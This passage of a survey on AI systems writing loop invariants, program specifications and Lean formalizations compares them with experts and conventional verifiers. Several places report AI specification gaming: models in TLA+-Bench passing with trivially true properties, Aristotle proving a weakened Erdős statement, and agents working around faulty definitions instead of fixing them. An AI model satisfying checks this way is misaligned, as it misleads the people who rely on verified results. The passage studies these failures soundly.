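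The current version of this work, *Quokka*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It covers 866 problems and nine models, and treats the two-question procedure as a verifier in its own right, which consistently outperforms earlier verifiers based on language models. The finding in *InvBench* still stands, because it compared those earlier tools with UAutomizer. Compared with UAutomizer, the new verifier's gain is mostly in speed. With GPT-5.2, Wei and colleagues solved 21 problems that UAutomizer alone could not solve within 60 seconds, but only one that it could not solve within 500 seconds. The larger set again consists of problems that UAutomizer can solve eventually, so there was little to gain at the longer limit.

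The choice of conventional verifier also makes a large difference. Pirzada and colleagues report that VerIbmc solved 431 of 499 problems with an open-weight model on a local machine, while CPAchecker, the best conventional verifier they tested, solved 282. They didn't test UAutomizer, but their collection includes the same 316 programs from LaM4Inv's designers, so the table combines their results with Wei and colleagues' figure for UAutomizer.

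| Tool | Uses a language model? | Programs solved, of 316 |
|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker | No | 198 |
| UAutomizer | No | 299 |
| VerIbmc | Yes | 305 |
| LORIS | Yes | 306 |
| LaM4Inv | Yes | 309 |
| Clause2Inv | Yes | 312 |

The teams used different machines and settings, so a difference of a few programs means little. Language models seem indispensable if the baseline is CPAchecker, but seem to add very little if it is UAutomizer. Conventional methods also account for much of VerIbmc's total. Of the 499 problems, 189 needed no language model, because VerIbmc's underlying verifier either settled them directly or proved them after trying simple comparisons between variables.

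### Programs with several loops

Most of those 316 programs are short, with a single loop over whole numbers. When a program has several loops, the invariant of one loop must provide the facts needed to prove another. Pirzada and colleagues also used 154 problems from a software verification competition, without excluding programs with nested loops, arrays or pointers. VerIbmc solved 85 of these and CPAchecker 76, a much smaller lead than on the simpler programs.

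*InvWeaver* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a sorting program to explain the difficulty. The outer loop takes the next item in a list, and the inner loop swaps it left until the item before it is no larger. Suppose the list begins 2, 5, 7, 4. The inner loop swaps 4 with 7, giving 2, 5, 4, 7, and then with 5, giving 2, 4, 5, 7.

The outer loop's invariant is that the part handled so far is in order. This is false halfway through the inner loop, at 2, 5, 4, 7, so the inner loop needs a different invariant. Its main parts are:

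- the items to the left of the moving item are in order (2, 5);
- the moving item and the items it has passed are in order (4, 7);
- no item on the left is larger than any item that the moving item has passed (neither 2 nor 5 exceeds 7).

The third part guarantees that the next swap, which puts 5 directly before 7, keeps the right-hand side in order. When the inner loop stops, the three parts together imply that the whole stretch is sorted.

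Earlier tools missed the second and third parts because they tried to repair each loop's invariant separately. Wu and colleagues' tool, InvWeaver, works backwards from the outer loop. It calculates the weakest condition that the inner loop has to establish for the outer invariant to remain true, and includes that condition in the model's next prompt as a target. If the repair creates a gap elsewhere, the tool repeats the calculation there.

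With GPT-5.5, InvWeaver solved 72 of 82 programs with several loops. The next best tool solved 40, and UAutomizer solved 28. Across all 152 programs in the study, including 70 with a single loop, InvWeaver's total fell from 140 to 110 when Wu and colleagues switched off the backwards calculation. So language models have a clear lead here, but they still need a conventional method to direct them. The evidence is also limited, because Wu and colleagues describe the programs as relatively small and prepared 58 of the 82 themselves from a standard algorithms textbook, which the models had probably seen in training.

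### Protocols for groups of computers

Distributed protocols, the rules by which several computers coordinate, are closer to the systems that companies depend on. The invariant must cover every combination of states the computers can reach, including those after a crash. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 29 protocols in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*.

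One of them, two-phase commit, lets a group of computers agree whether to carry out or abort a transaction. Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 attempts at a complete invariant before running out of time. Each attempt had 13 to 26 parts, many of them correct. But the model often included the rule that an abort signal goes out only if some computer has not voted yes. This is false, because a computer may vote yes and then crash. The checker's counterexample applied to the whole invariant and did not show which part was wrong, so the model kept switching between similar versions.

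Cao and colleagues' tool, IC3Syn, avoids this by using IC3, a conventional method that breaks the search into small tasks. Each task is to rule out one state that the current invariant allows but that can lead to a violation of the safety requirement. In the first such state for two-phase commit, only one computer has received an abort signal. The model proposes conditions that would exclude this state, and the tool keeps one after checking it. Here it kept the condition that the signal has gone to every computer or to none. IC3Syn found a full invariant in 171 seconds with two calls to the model.

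IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols, while the model alone found them for 23. IC3PO, a conventional tool, solved 26 and was often faster on those. IC3Syn took about 75 minutes on the hardest protocol, an industrial-scale one for reconfiguring a group of servers, which none of the four other tools solved. IC3Syn searches for invariants on a small, finite version of each protocol. Cao and colleagues then proved that every invariant holds for any number of computers, and AI agents wrote most of those proofs.

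### What the tests show about people

None of these studies gave its problems to people, so there is no human success rate or solving time to compare with the figures above. The tests rank AI tools against each other and against conventional software. Wu and colleagues describe how a person would derive the invariant for the sorting program, but only to explain their method.

Cao and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that experts often take weeks to months to find invariants for distributed protocols. This is the closest thing to a human baseline, but they didn't measure it on their 29 protocols, and it may include work that IC3Syn's running time leaves out. Still, two working weeks is about 80 hours, and even a tenth of that is much longer than 75 minutes. AI tools probably now find such invariants faster than experts do.

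The evidence that AI finds invariants experts could not is weaker. Wu and colleagues say that people wrote the reference invariants for their programs by hand, which suggests that specialists with enough time could solve most of the problems, perhaps including some of the ten that InvWeaver failed. But all these tests used models available by July 2026, so the results may understate what current systems can do.

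### Why a cheap, exact checker favours machines

An automatic checker can discard wrong guesses without anyone reading them, so a model can be useful even if it is right too rarely for a person with the same success rate to be of much use. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly and its guesses are independent, then 50 guesses will include at least one correct one 92% of the time.

More guesses help, but less than a simple calculation predicts, because some problems stay unsolved however often the model tries. With instructions alone, GPT-4o solved 27% of Akhond and colleagues' problems in 10 guesses and 49% in 50. If all the problems had been equally hard and the guesses independent, 50 guesses would have solved 79%. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, making 16 guesses instead of one raised the share of easy problems for which Claude Opus 4.1 found a correct invariant from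 18.6% to 37.2%.

The checker can also produce training data. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o write new programs with assertions, kept those that UAutomizer could prove, and extracted the invariants from UAutomizer's records. This gave 3,589 examples without human labelling. After training on them, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B saved time on 29.2% of the easy problems, up from 8%, though it did not improve on the hard ones.

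These advantages shrink when checking is slow. UAutomizer's definite answers are reliable, but it does not always give one. In Wei and colleagues' analysis of GPT-5.2's failures, it refuted the proposed invariant in 56 cases and ran out of time in 490 others. In one of those 490, two variables start at zero and grow by one on each pass, and the model proposed that they are always equal. A person can see at once that this is true, but UAutomizer could not prove it in time.

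### What the checker takes for granted

Each of these tests supplies the property to prove. Wei and colleagues illustrate their method with a program in which a variable *x* always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. That invariant proves the assertion that *x* is never 145, since 145 leaves a remainder of 5. The invariant is correct, strong enough and not obvious, but it doesn't show why it matters whether *x* equals 145. The training examples have the same limitation, because the researchers kept assertions for being provable, whether or not the assertions were useful.

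The property may also be weaker than it looks. Like the sorting specification discussed earlier, the contract that Wu and colleagues supply for their sorting program requires the list to be ordered but not to contain the original items. InvWeaver's invariant does prove this contract. A tool might well find the stronger invariant that a full contract would need, but checking the three conditions would not reveal that a requirement was missing.

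A proof can also rest on a false assumption about the real machine. Pirzada and colleagues report that 14 of VerIbmc's 431 solutions hold only if whole numbers can grow without limit, but in C they have a fixed size and can overflow. Pirzada and colleagues made this assumption to make their results comparable with those of other tools, and VerIbmc can check for overflow when users ask. Somebody still has to decide whether a proof that assumes unlimited numbers is good enough for the program.

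## Comparisons with program specifications written by experts

Specifying what a program should do takes a different skill from finding an invariant that helps prove the program correct. Researchers have mostly tested AI-written specifications on short programming problems, checking them against test cases or specifications written by experts.

### Testing a specification on right and wrong outputs

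Yang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using a method they call COINS. They had written their own specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Six language models then wrote specifications for the same problems. Each model was given the English description and a correct Python program, which it could use to resolve ambiguities in the description.

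The problem of sorting only the items at positions divisible by three shows how the test works. For the input [5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2], the items at positions 0, 3 and 6 are 5, 4 and 2, so the correct output is [2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5]. COINS inserts this input and output into the specification, turning it into a statement about those particular numbers. A language model then tries to prove the statement. If Rocq accepts the proof, the specification accepts the correct output.

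A good specification must also reject wrong outputs. Suppose its author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The specification would then accept the output [2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 9], in which a 9 has replaced the 5, because 2, 4 and 9 are in order and the other items have stayed where they were. A proof that the specification accepts this output would show that it is too weak.

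The correct outputs come from an extended version of HumanEval, which averages 756 per problem. To get wrong ones, Yang and colleagues put small faults into the correct programs, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and collected ten wrong outputs for each problem. A specification passes if it compiles, the prover shows that it accepts every correct output, and the prover finds no proof that it accepts any wrong one.

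### Experts and models under the same test

Yang and colleagues chose the prover by trying all six models on the expert specifications. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, so they used it to evaluate every specification in the study, whoever had written it. The table shows the results for the 164 problems.

| Author of the specifications | First correct output accepted | Passed the whole test |
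|---|---|---|
| Experts | 124 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7 | 2 |

The models' pass rates ranged from 1.22% to 28.05%, and the best model came within four problems of the experts. Many of the models' failures were errors of grammar or type. COINS discards any specification that doesn't compile, with no chance for the model to repair it, and this removed 36 of Gemini's specifications and 151 of DeepSeek's. For the three strongest models, the most common cause was mixing up types that are distinct in Rocq, such as natural numbers and integers. Of Gemini's 128 specifications that compiled, 36% passed, compared with 30% of the experts' 164, though Gemini's may have compiled more often on the easier problems.

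Yang and colleagues also pooled the six models, counting a problem as solved if any model's specification passed. The pool solved 59 problems and the experts 50. Both solved 29, the models alone solved 30, and the experts alone solved 21. Because the pool had six attempts at each problem and the experts had one, comparing Gemini alone (46) with the experts (50) is a fairer way to judge who writes better specifications.

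For the 29 problems where both AI and experts had a passing specification, Yang and colleagues tried to prove that the two specifications were equivalent. They succeeded for 9. For 3 more, they could prove only that one specification implied the other, but they read these pairs by hand and found them equivalent. The other 17 remain undecided.

### What a failed proof means

A completed proof is conclusive, but an attempt can fail because of either the specification or the prover. This matters in COINS because one missing proof among hundreds fails a specification. If Gemini had a 99.9% chance of finding each proof and the attempts were independent, it would find all 756 only 47% of the time. Yang and colleagues describe cases in which the specification was right but the proof still failed. In some of these, Rocq ran out of memory because a test case contained a large number and the specification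 used Rocq's simplest number type, which builds each number by counting up from zero.

The style of a specification also affects its score. Yang and colleagues rewrote the expert specifications without recursive functions, and Gemini proved far fewer of the test cases for the new version, although both versions describe the same behaviour. Using Gemini as the only judge may therefore favour specifications written the way Gemini writes them. Yang and colleagues checked for this bias by having other models judge their own specifications. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 18 of its own, fewer than the 24 that Gemini passed. That makes Gemini the better prover, but it may still find proofs most easily for specifications in its own style.

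The small overlap of 29 problems is hard to interpret for the same reason. Yang and colleagues take it as a sign that people and models have complementary strengths. But if the two groups' passes were unrelated, they would share about 18 problems by chance, so an overlap of 29 could also arise if both groups wrote mostly good specifications and the prover failed haphazardly on many of them.

COINS provides even less evidence about specifications that are too weak. Testing with wrong outputs eliminated none of the model-written or expert-written specifications that had passed on the correct outputs. Perhaps none was too weak. But Gemini first checked informally whether a specification accepted the wrong output, and attempted a proof only if the answer was yes, so a mistake in the informal check would have let a weak specification through.

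Some of the models' specifications were certainly wrong. One problem was to find the longest string in a list, or the first of the longest if several tie. Claude Opus 4.5's specification compiled, but it required every position where the answer occurs to be no later than every position holding a longest string. In the list ["a", "a"], the answer "a" occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 ≤ 0 and rejects the correct answer.

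The models in COINS date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest three from the second half of 2025. Yang and colleagues believe their specifications are better than the models', but they don't treat their own as beyond doubt. An audit of another set of expert specifications, for almost the same problems, suggests they are right to be cautious.

### Errors in the experts' answers

*CLEVER* (2025) sets a stricter test on 161 of the HumanEval problems in Lean, another proof assistant. The model reads the English description, writes a specification, and must prove it equivalent to a hidden one that an expert wrote. It must also write a program and prove that the program satisfies the expert's specification.

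When the benchmark appeared, the best systems completed the whole task for one problem. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) raised this to 59 by using Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that could run Lean and search its libraries. The gain came partly from better models and partly from a longer time limit, an hour per attempt instead of ten minutes.

Whenever an agent couldn't prove the two specifications equivalent, Sosso and colleagues had it argue that its own was wrong, that the expert's was wrong, or that both were reasonable readings of the description. Through these arguments, they identified errors in 80 of the 161 expert specifications. They sent every finding to CLEVER's designers, who reviewed and accepted them all.

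In 48 of the 80 cases, the expert wrote a condition incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake was to write "and" instead of "if". One specification needed the condition "if the modulus *p* is positive, the result is correct", but the expert wrote "*p* is positive and the result is correct". When *p* is 0, no output satisfies this. In 12 other specifications, missing parentheses caused Lean to group the conditions differently from what the expert intended. In other cases, the expert misstated the problem itself. One specification for encrypting text shifted the letters in the wrong direction and so described decryption, and another required the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest.

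The expert also made a mistake on the longest-string problem. The expert's specification used "or" where it needed "and", so it didn't require the answer to be a longest string and accepts wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5's specification for the same problem rejects a correct answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than the experts, according to the agents' own assessment. With a minimal prompt, it produced a valid specification for 147 of the 161 problems, or 91%. Over three rounds with different instructions, it produced at least one valid specification for 159. Its mistakes also differed from the experts' mistakes. It rarely misused Lean, but it sometimes left out a necessary constraint.

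The count of 80 errors in the expert specifications is more trustworthy than the figures of 147 and 159. CLEVER's designers confirmed the 80 errors, though they had good reason to object to any wrong finding. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, also attributed most of the same faults to the experts. No outside expert checked the 147 or the 159. Claude made those judgements while comparing its work with the reference, and Sosso and colleagues inspected them. When Claude later tried to write programs for its specifications, the attempts exposed a few defects that the comparison had missed.

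CLEVER also made the experts' task harder by requiring specifications that Lean cannot simply execute, so that a model couldn't copy the program out of the specification. Yang and colleagues found that a similar restriction made specifications longer and harder to read, which probably makes mistakes more likely.

An error rate of one half is also not typical of expert work. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues had AI provers work on 49 problems from CLEVER and 189 from *VERINA* (2025), a similar benchmark in Lean. The provers found faults in 17 of the CLEVER problems but only 6 of the VERINA ones, counting faulty programs as well as faulty specifications. The experiment relied on attempted proofs alone, a method that later exposed only about half of CLEVER's faulty specifications, so the true number for VERINA may be higher, but it would still be far below CLEVER's.

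The audit therefore gives some confidence that the best models of early 2026 could find errors that specialists had overlooked in their own specifications for short, familiar problems. The models probably also wrote better specifications than this particular group of specialists, though that is less certain.

### When both readings are reasonable

For 13 further problems, the expert specification was sound but no AI specification matched it, because the problem description could be read in more than one way. In two of these, the expert specification accepted the output in any order, while the AI specification required it to keep the order of the input. Neither is a mistake, but CLEVER counts the AI specification as a failure.

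Sosso and colleagues tried to get more matches by asking Claude to write down every admissible reading of a problem, up to four. On the 105 problems where its previous round had not matched the reference, Claude wrote 290 candidate specifications. Only 15 were equivalent to the expert's, and these covered 11 problems. Faulty references, which a good specification should not match, account for most of the misses. But on the 80 problems with a sound reference, the extra round raised the number of matches only from 61 to 65.

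In one of the 13, the expert had shown better judgement. The task is to find a zero of a polynomial of odd degree, and the benchmark requires the answer to be a fraction. The AI specifications required an exact zero, following the literal wording of the description. But the only real zero of *x*³ + 2 is irrational, so no program can meet that specification. The expert had asked for an approximate zero within a fixed tolerance. The description doesn't mention a tolerance, so the models could not have guessed it, but they could have detected that the exact version was impossible.

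### Scoring without an expert's answer

If expert specifications contain so many errors, a set of examples might be a better standard. Lahiri describes a measure that needs only pairs of inputs and outputs. A specification should accept each correct pair and reject versions of it with a changed output. Its completeness score is the share of changed outputs it rejects.

This measure exposed the flaw in GPT-4's specification for the common elements of two lists. The specification required every number in the result to occur in both lists, but did not require every shared number to appear in the result, so an empty list satisfied it. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". Over the whole collection, the automated measure found three wrong labels and two specifications that copying errors had made inconsistent, all of which the reviewers had missed. These experts were judging specifications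 rather than writing them, and they overlooked the same kind of weakness that recurs throughout CLEVER.

VERINA scores specifications similarly. An AI prover first tries to determine whether the specification accepts the right behaviour and rejects the wrong behaviour, but according to Sosso and colleagues it rarely succeeds. When it fails, VERINA runs tests, including 1,000 automatically generated ones. Doubling that number barely changed the results. Using tests avoids the main weakness of COINS, because a specification doesn't fail merely for being hard to prove things about. However, tests can miss a fault that shows up only on unusual inputs.

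VeriEquivBench, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses no reference specification. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the benchmark has 2,389 algorithmic problems, and a model's specification scores well if an automatic verifier can prove it equivalent to the model's own program. This test rules out specifications too weak to determine what the program does, but it can't detect a misunderstanding of the user's request that the program and the specification share.

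A 2024 experiment measured how useful AI-written specifications were, rather than how correct. Endres and colleagues had language models write postconditions for Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs in large projects. Lahiri reports that these postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that the long-established tool Daikon missed. Daikon infers invariants from a program's runs, so its invariants can easily include buggy behaviour, whereas a model can work from a separate description of what the program should do. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, and the result is now mainly evidence that AI-written specifications had practical value early on. The experiment compared the models with Daikon, so it doesn't show how many bugs an expert's postconditions would have caught.

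### Specifications of whole systems

Each HumanEval problem covers a single function, usually a few lines long. Engineers also specify entire systems, such as a group of servers that must agree on a transaction, and TLA+ is one of the main languages for doing so. A TLA+ specification describes the states a system can start in and the steps it can take. A program called a model checker then explores every state the system can reach and reports whether any violates a stated property.

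In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) gave six models short English descriptions of 100 systems whose specifications they had collected from public repositories. Each model's specification had to pass the model checker using the original specification's settings file. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. It wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time, but only 16% of its specifications passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 10%, GPT-5 reached 4%, and none of the three open-weight models exceeded 1%.

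Many of the failures came from mismatched names. The settings file refers to parts of the specification by name, and the models weren't given that file. In a simple clock specification, one model named its main formula "Spec" where the file used "HC", and it introduced a constant that the file didn't define, so the model checker couldn't run the specification. Mismatches like this account for 64% of the failures of the three strongest models. When Bisharat and colleagues supplied the names, Claude's score rose to 26%.

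An expert who read the same description would often choose different names too, but the study didn't test any experts. The original specifications pass because their settings files were made for them. The 16% therefore doesn't show that models are worse than people at this task, and the 26% is the better estimate of how well models describe systems.

Even that figure may be too high, because the settings file only names the property to check, and the model's specification defines it. A model could pass by defining a property that is trivially true. The three strongest models wrote 30 specifications that passed without help on names, and Bisharat and colleagues examined them. In nine, the system never left its initial state. Nine others checked only that variables held the right type of value, which places no restriction on how the system behaves. The remaining 12, or 4% of 300 attempts, checked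 something substantial.

The three strongest models together were correct on 25% of the basic problems but only 2% of the intermediate and advanced ones. This suggests that results for short functions do not carry over to larger systems, at least for models of late 2025.

Low scores in this field are sometimes poor evidence of what the models can do. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open-weight models with four styles of prompt. One style produced correct specifications 8.6% of the time, and the other three scored zero. They attribute those zeros to failures such as clashing directories and missing files.

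### Contracts and the annotations around them

Some verifiers need much more than a statement of what a function should do. VeriFast checks C programs for errors such as using memory they have already released, and its users must guide it through the proof with detailed annotations. In an example from Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, a 16-line program that adds a node to the end of a linked list has 34 lines of supporting annotations.

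The expert's contract has a precondition that the input list contains no loops and a postcondition that the output list contains none. It is far from complete, since a function that returned the list unchanged would satisfy it.

Fan and colleagues gave 303 C functions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which they chose from ten models in a pilot study. Each function came in three versions, with an English description, a formal contract, or a contract that also included details VeriFast needs. The models had to supply everything else. The table shows how often VeriFast accepted the result.

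| What the model received | Average of the three models | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| English description | 24.6% | 36.0% |
| Formal contract | 29.5% | 38.9% |
| Contract with extra details | 39.9% | 44.2% |

The expert versions of all 303 functions pass, so the experts are well ahead on this measure. But they could correct their annotations until VeriFast accepted them, while Fan and colleagues scored the models on what they first produced. The models are also old, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to the frontier in the second half of 2025. Such scores go out of date quickly, as the rise from 1 problem to 59 on CLEVER shows.

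Fan and colleagues repaired 354 failed attempts by hand and found that 94% of the errors came from poor knowledge of VeriFast and similar verifiers, not from faulty logic. In one case, a function merged two data structures, and the proof required the minimum value of an empty one. The structure's definition contained that fact, but VeriFast doesn't expand a definition without an annotation, which the model had omitted. A verifier can detect every mistake of this kind, so models that receive its error messages and try again have a good chance of fixing them.

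VeriFast can't check whether a contract matches its English description, so Fan and colleagues had at least two people compare each output with the input. When a model started from English, its contract was equivalent to the intended one or stronger in 83% of cases. When it started from a formal contract, it preserved or strengthened that contract in 97%. The judges agreed only moderately often. They initially disagreed more than 275 times over the contracts written from English and had to settle each disagreement by discussion. Fan and colleagues attributed these disagreements to ambiguity in the descriptions.

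## Formal statements in mathematics: audits and very long proofs

Translating a theorem into Lean often goes wrong, even though mathematicians write theorems far more precisely than programmers describe functions. A formal statement that doesn't match what its author meant is called a misformalization, and both experts and AI systems make them. These errors matter more now that AI systems write formal proofs too long for anyone to read, because readers have to rely on the statement instead.

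### What a proof checker certifies

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard's Lean version covers all natural numbers. It looks right and compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false and nobody can prove it.

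Other Lean conventions cause similar accidents. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that Lean gives a value to expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. Dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. A Lean formula can therefore look like the one in a textbook but mean something different for a few inputs.

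An error that makes a formal statement too strong is easier to notice than one that makes it too weak. Every attempt to prove the faulty version of Fermat's theorem fails, and eventually somebody asks why. If the statement is too weak, the proof becomes easier, and Lean accepts it.

### Fifty theorems from a leading journal

The most careful comparison of expert and AI work on formal statements is AnnalsChallenge, which Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) describe in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. The team read all 207 papers the journal published between 2020 and mid-2026 and graded them by how hard it would be to state the main theorem in Lean. Over ten months, they then wrote formal statements for 50 of them by hand. Of these 50, 36 came from the 40 papers in the easiest of five grades, and none came from the 74 papers in the hardest two.

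The team included mathematicians with Lean experience from a range of fields. After writing each statement, they reviewed it for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and differences from the paper. When a paper was unclear, they asked its authors.

They ran three AI audits of each file only after this, using Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. They gave the AI system the paper and the Lean file and asked it to look for subtle errors, including errors in the definitions. They suggested testing special cases and trying to prove or disprove them. They also suggested looking for a disproof of the whole theorem, or a proof much simpler than the published one, since either would point to a misformalization.

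| Result of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No issue of mathematical significance | 32 |
| Mistake in the experts' formal statement | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the published paper, making the printed theorem false | 7 |

One of the seven papers concerns random subsets of a finite set, formed by including each element with probability *p*, independently of the others. The theorem covers properties that a subset can't lose by gaining elements, such as "contains the element *x*". The threshold of a property is the value of *p* at which the random subset has the property half the time. According to the theorem, the threshold is at most a constant times a second quantity times log ℓ, where ℓ is the size of the largest minimal set. A set is minimal if it has the property but would lose it if any element were removed.

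For the property "contains *x*", the only minimal set is {*x*}, so ℓ = 1. The random subset contains *x* with probability *p*, so the threshold is 1/2. But log 1 = 0, so the theorem would require 1/2 to be at most 0. The theorem holds only if ℓ is at least 2, an assumption that the paper doesn't state.

Browning and colleagues call nearly all such slips trivial, and no specialist would try to use the theorem in this case. Another theorem, about polynomials of degree *n*, fails when *n* = 2, and a third needs a set to be non-empty. They list slips in nine papers and credit human review with finding those in two, including a definition with "least" where the author meant "greatest". The experts missed the slips in the other seven.

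The 11 mistakes in the formal statements are stronger evidence about AI and experts. More than a fifth of the statements were wrong, even though specialists had written and reviewed them with unusual care. This error rate is much lower than the rate for expert specifications in CLEVER, but these experts had more time and a round of review. The count doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from slight ones.

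People decided which of the AI findings were right, and the paper doesn't give the number they rejected, so we can't tell how many false alarms the experts had to read to find the 11 mistakes. No one asked an AI system to write the 50 statements from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that AI review improves the work of good experts, but it doesn't show whether AI would have written better statements alone.

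Nobody has reported another mistake since the release, and AI systems have tested most of the statements by proving them. By 2 October 2026, a system from the company Axiom Math had produced accepted proofs for 40 of the 50. Each proof shows that the statement is true, though the statement could still be too weak. Browning and colleagues also report that, by the same date, contributors had merged 511 corrections of misformalizations into FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, mostly of open problems.

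### Audits of whole benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited a much larger and less carefully made body of statements. It came from five collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers, in 13 versions with about 10,000 problems in total. Most of the checks used conventional programs. For example, wherever a statement contains a division, a program tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero and issues a warning if it fails.

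The programs produced 4,833 findings. Not all of these are distinct errors, because some warnings are false alarms and the same problem may appear in several versions. The programs could certify the fault in 398 of the findings, for instance with values that contradict the supposed theorem or with a proof that its hypotheses can never all be true. Half of the 398 were unsound axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Such an axiom lets an AI prover cite a statement as if somebody had already proved it.

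Some faults were in the informal problem itself, so a better translation couldn't fix them. One ProverBench problem concerns the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. With *u* = *y* − 2*x*, it gives the general solution as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. But *x* = 0, *y* = 1 is a solution that makes the left side √3, which isn't a power of 2 + √3. A faithful translation of the problem would therefore be a false theorem. The correct formula is *u* + *x*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ.

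Faults like these distort the scores of AI provers in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two provers on 20 problems with certified faults, and neither solved any. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Weak statements inflate scores, since they let a prover get credit for solving an easier problem.

Conventional programs can't judge whether a statement captures the intended mathematics, so the team also tested language models on 92 problems with known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. This gives some idea of the number missing from the AnnalsChallenge study, although GPT-5.2 is older than the models used there and the problems were different. An auditor can be useful even if three-quarters of its alarms are false, provided an expert can dismiss them quickly. Experts can manage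 this for 50 statements, but dismissing false alarms across thousands of connected definitions could take more time than they have.

### Proving the wrong problem

An AI system can also expose a misformalization by proving it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe this happening with Problem 124 in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Alexeev, a researcher working through the database, had set up an automated process in which ChatGPT explained known proofs and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated them into Lean. On Problem 124, Aristotle found a proof by itself. Nobody had noticed that the formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős had intended until this trivial proof appeared. In Problem 480, the process exposed a simpler mistake, the condition *m* ≠ 0 in place of *n* ≠ 0.

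Aristotle satisfied a theorem's formal statement in a way that the people who wrote it hadn't foreseen, as the robot in the introduction did with its objective for the red block. In mathematics this did little harm, because experts expected the problem to be hard and were suspicious of a trivial proof. They would have no such warning if a weak statement still needed a long proof.

### AI translators and AI judges

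In these audits, AI systems mostly checked statements that somebody else had written. The results are worse when AI systems both write and approve the statements, at least for models from 2025. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) studied miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems. Two specialised models, Herald and Kimina, translated the problems into Lean. An automated judge then translated each result back into English and used a language model to compare it with the original. Experts who knew Lean also reviewed the Lean translations.

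The table gives the share of problems with an acceptable translation. Each range covers the two halves of the original benchmark.

| Translator and attempts per problem | Accepted by the automated judge | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Herald, 128 attempts | 97–98% | 63–70% |
| Kimina, 128 attempts | 98% | 88–91% |
| Herald, 1 attempt | 50–51% | 55–59% |
| Kimina, 1 attempt | 58–59% | 82–88% |

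With one attempt, the judge was stricter than the experts and must have rejected many good translations. With 128 attempts it was far too lenient, because one wrongly accepted translation was enough to count as a success. A judge that wrongly accepts 3% of bad translations would accept at least one of 128 independent bad attempts 98% of the time. For Kimina, the extra attempts raised the judge's figure by about 40 percentage points but the experts' figure by no more than about 6.

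Guess-and-check works well for loop invariants because a proof checker never accepts a wrong one. If another language model does the checking instead, more guesses also mean more chances that it will accept a wrong one.

Inflated scores of this kind had hidden how poorly the translator and prover worked together. Researchers had reported 97% accuracy for the best translator and 71% for Kimina's prover, which suggests that a combined system could solve about 69% of the problems. Ospanov and colleagues compared the final proofs with the original questions and found that it solved 35%. Part of the gap came from miniF2F itself. The team found that the formal and informal versions did not match for more than half the problems, and many of the formal versions were much easier.

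### A textbook full of definitions

A competition problem uses standard concepts already in Lean's library, but a textbook introduces its own, and each later result depends on them. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) had agents based mainly on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 translate almost an entire logic textbook into 85,000 lines of Lean. The agents planned and wrote the definitions, tried to prove the theorems, and searched for counterexamples to their own statements.

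One mistake was in the rule that lets us conclude that a fact is true of every object once we have proved it for an arbitrary object *y*. The rule applies only if we have assumed nothing about *y*. The textbook gives this condition at the very end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Without the condition, the rule lets us go from "if *y* is even, then *y* is even" to "if *y* is even, then every number is even". Lean accepted the definition because it was well formed, even though the logic it described was faulty.

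The omission caused trouble only later, when an agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that depended on the rule. The agent couldn't tell whether the theorem was hard or the definition was wrong, and a human expert traced the failure to the omission. Feng and colleagues found that agents that inherited a wrong definition tended to work around it instead of correcting it. Unfaithful statements accumulated on top of the definition, and the experts then had to undo the whole chain.

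Agents did most of the writing, but the experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. A reader who trusted the compiled library before the experts had finished would have relied on many wrong definitions.

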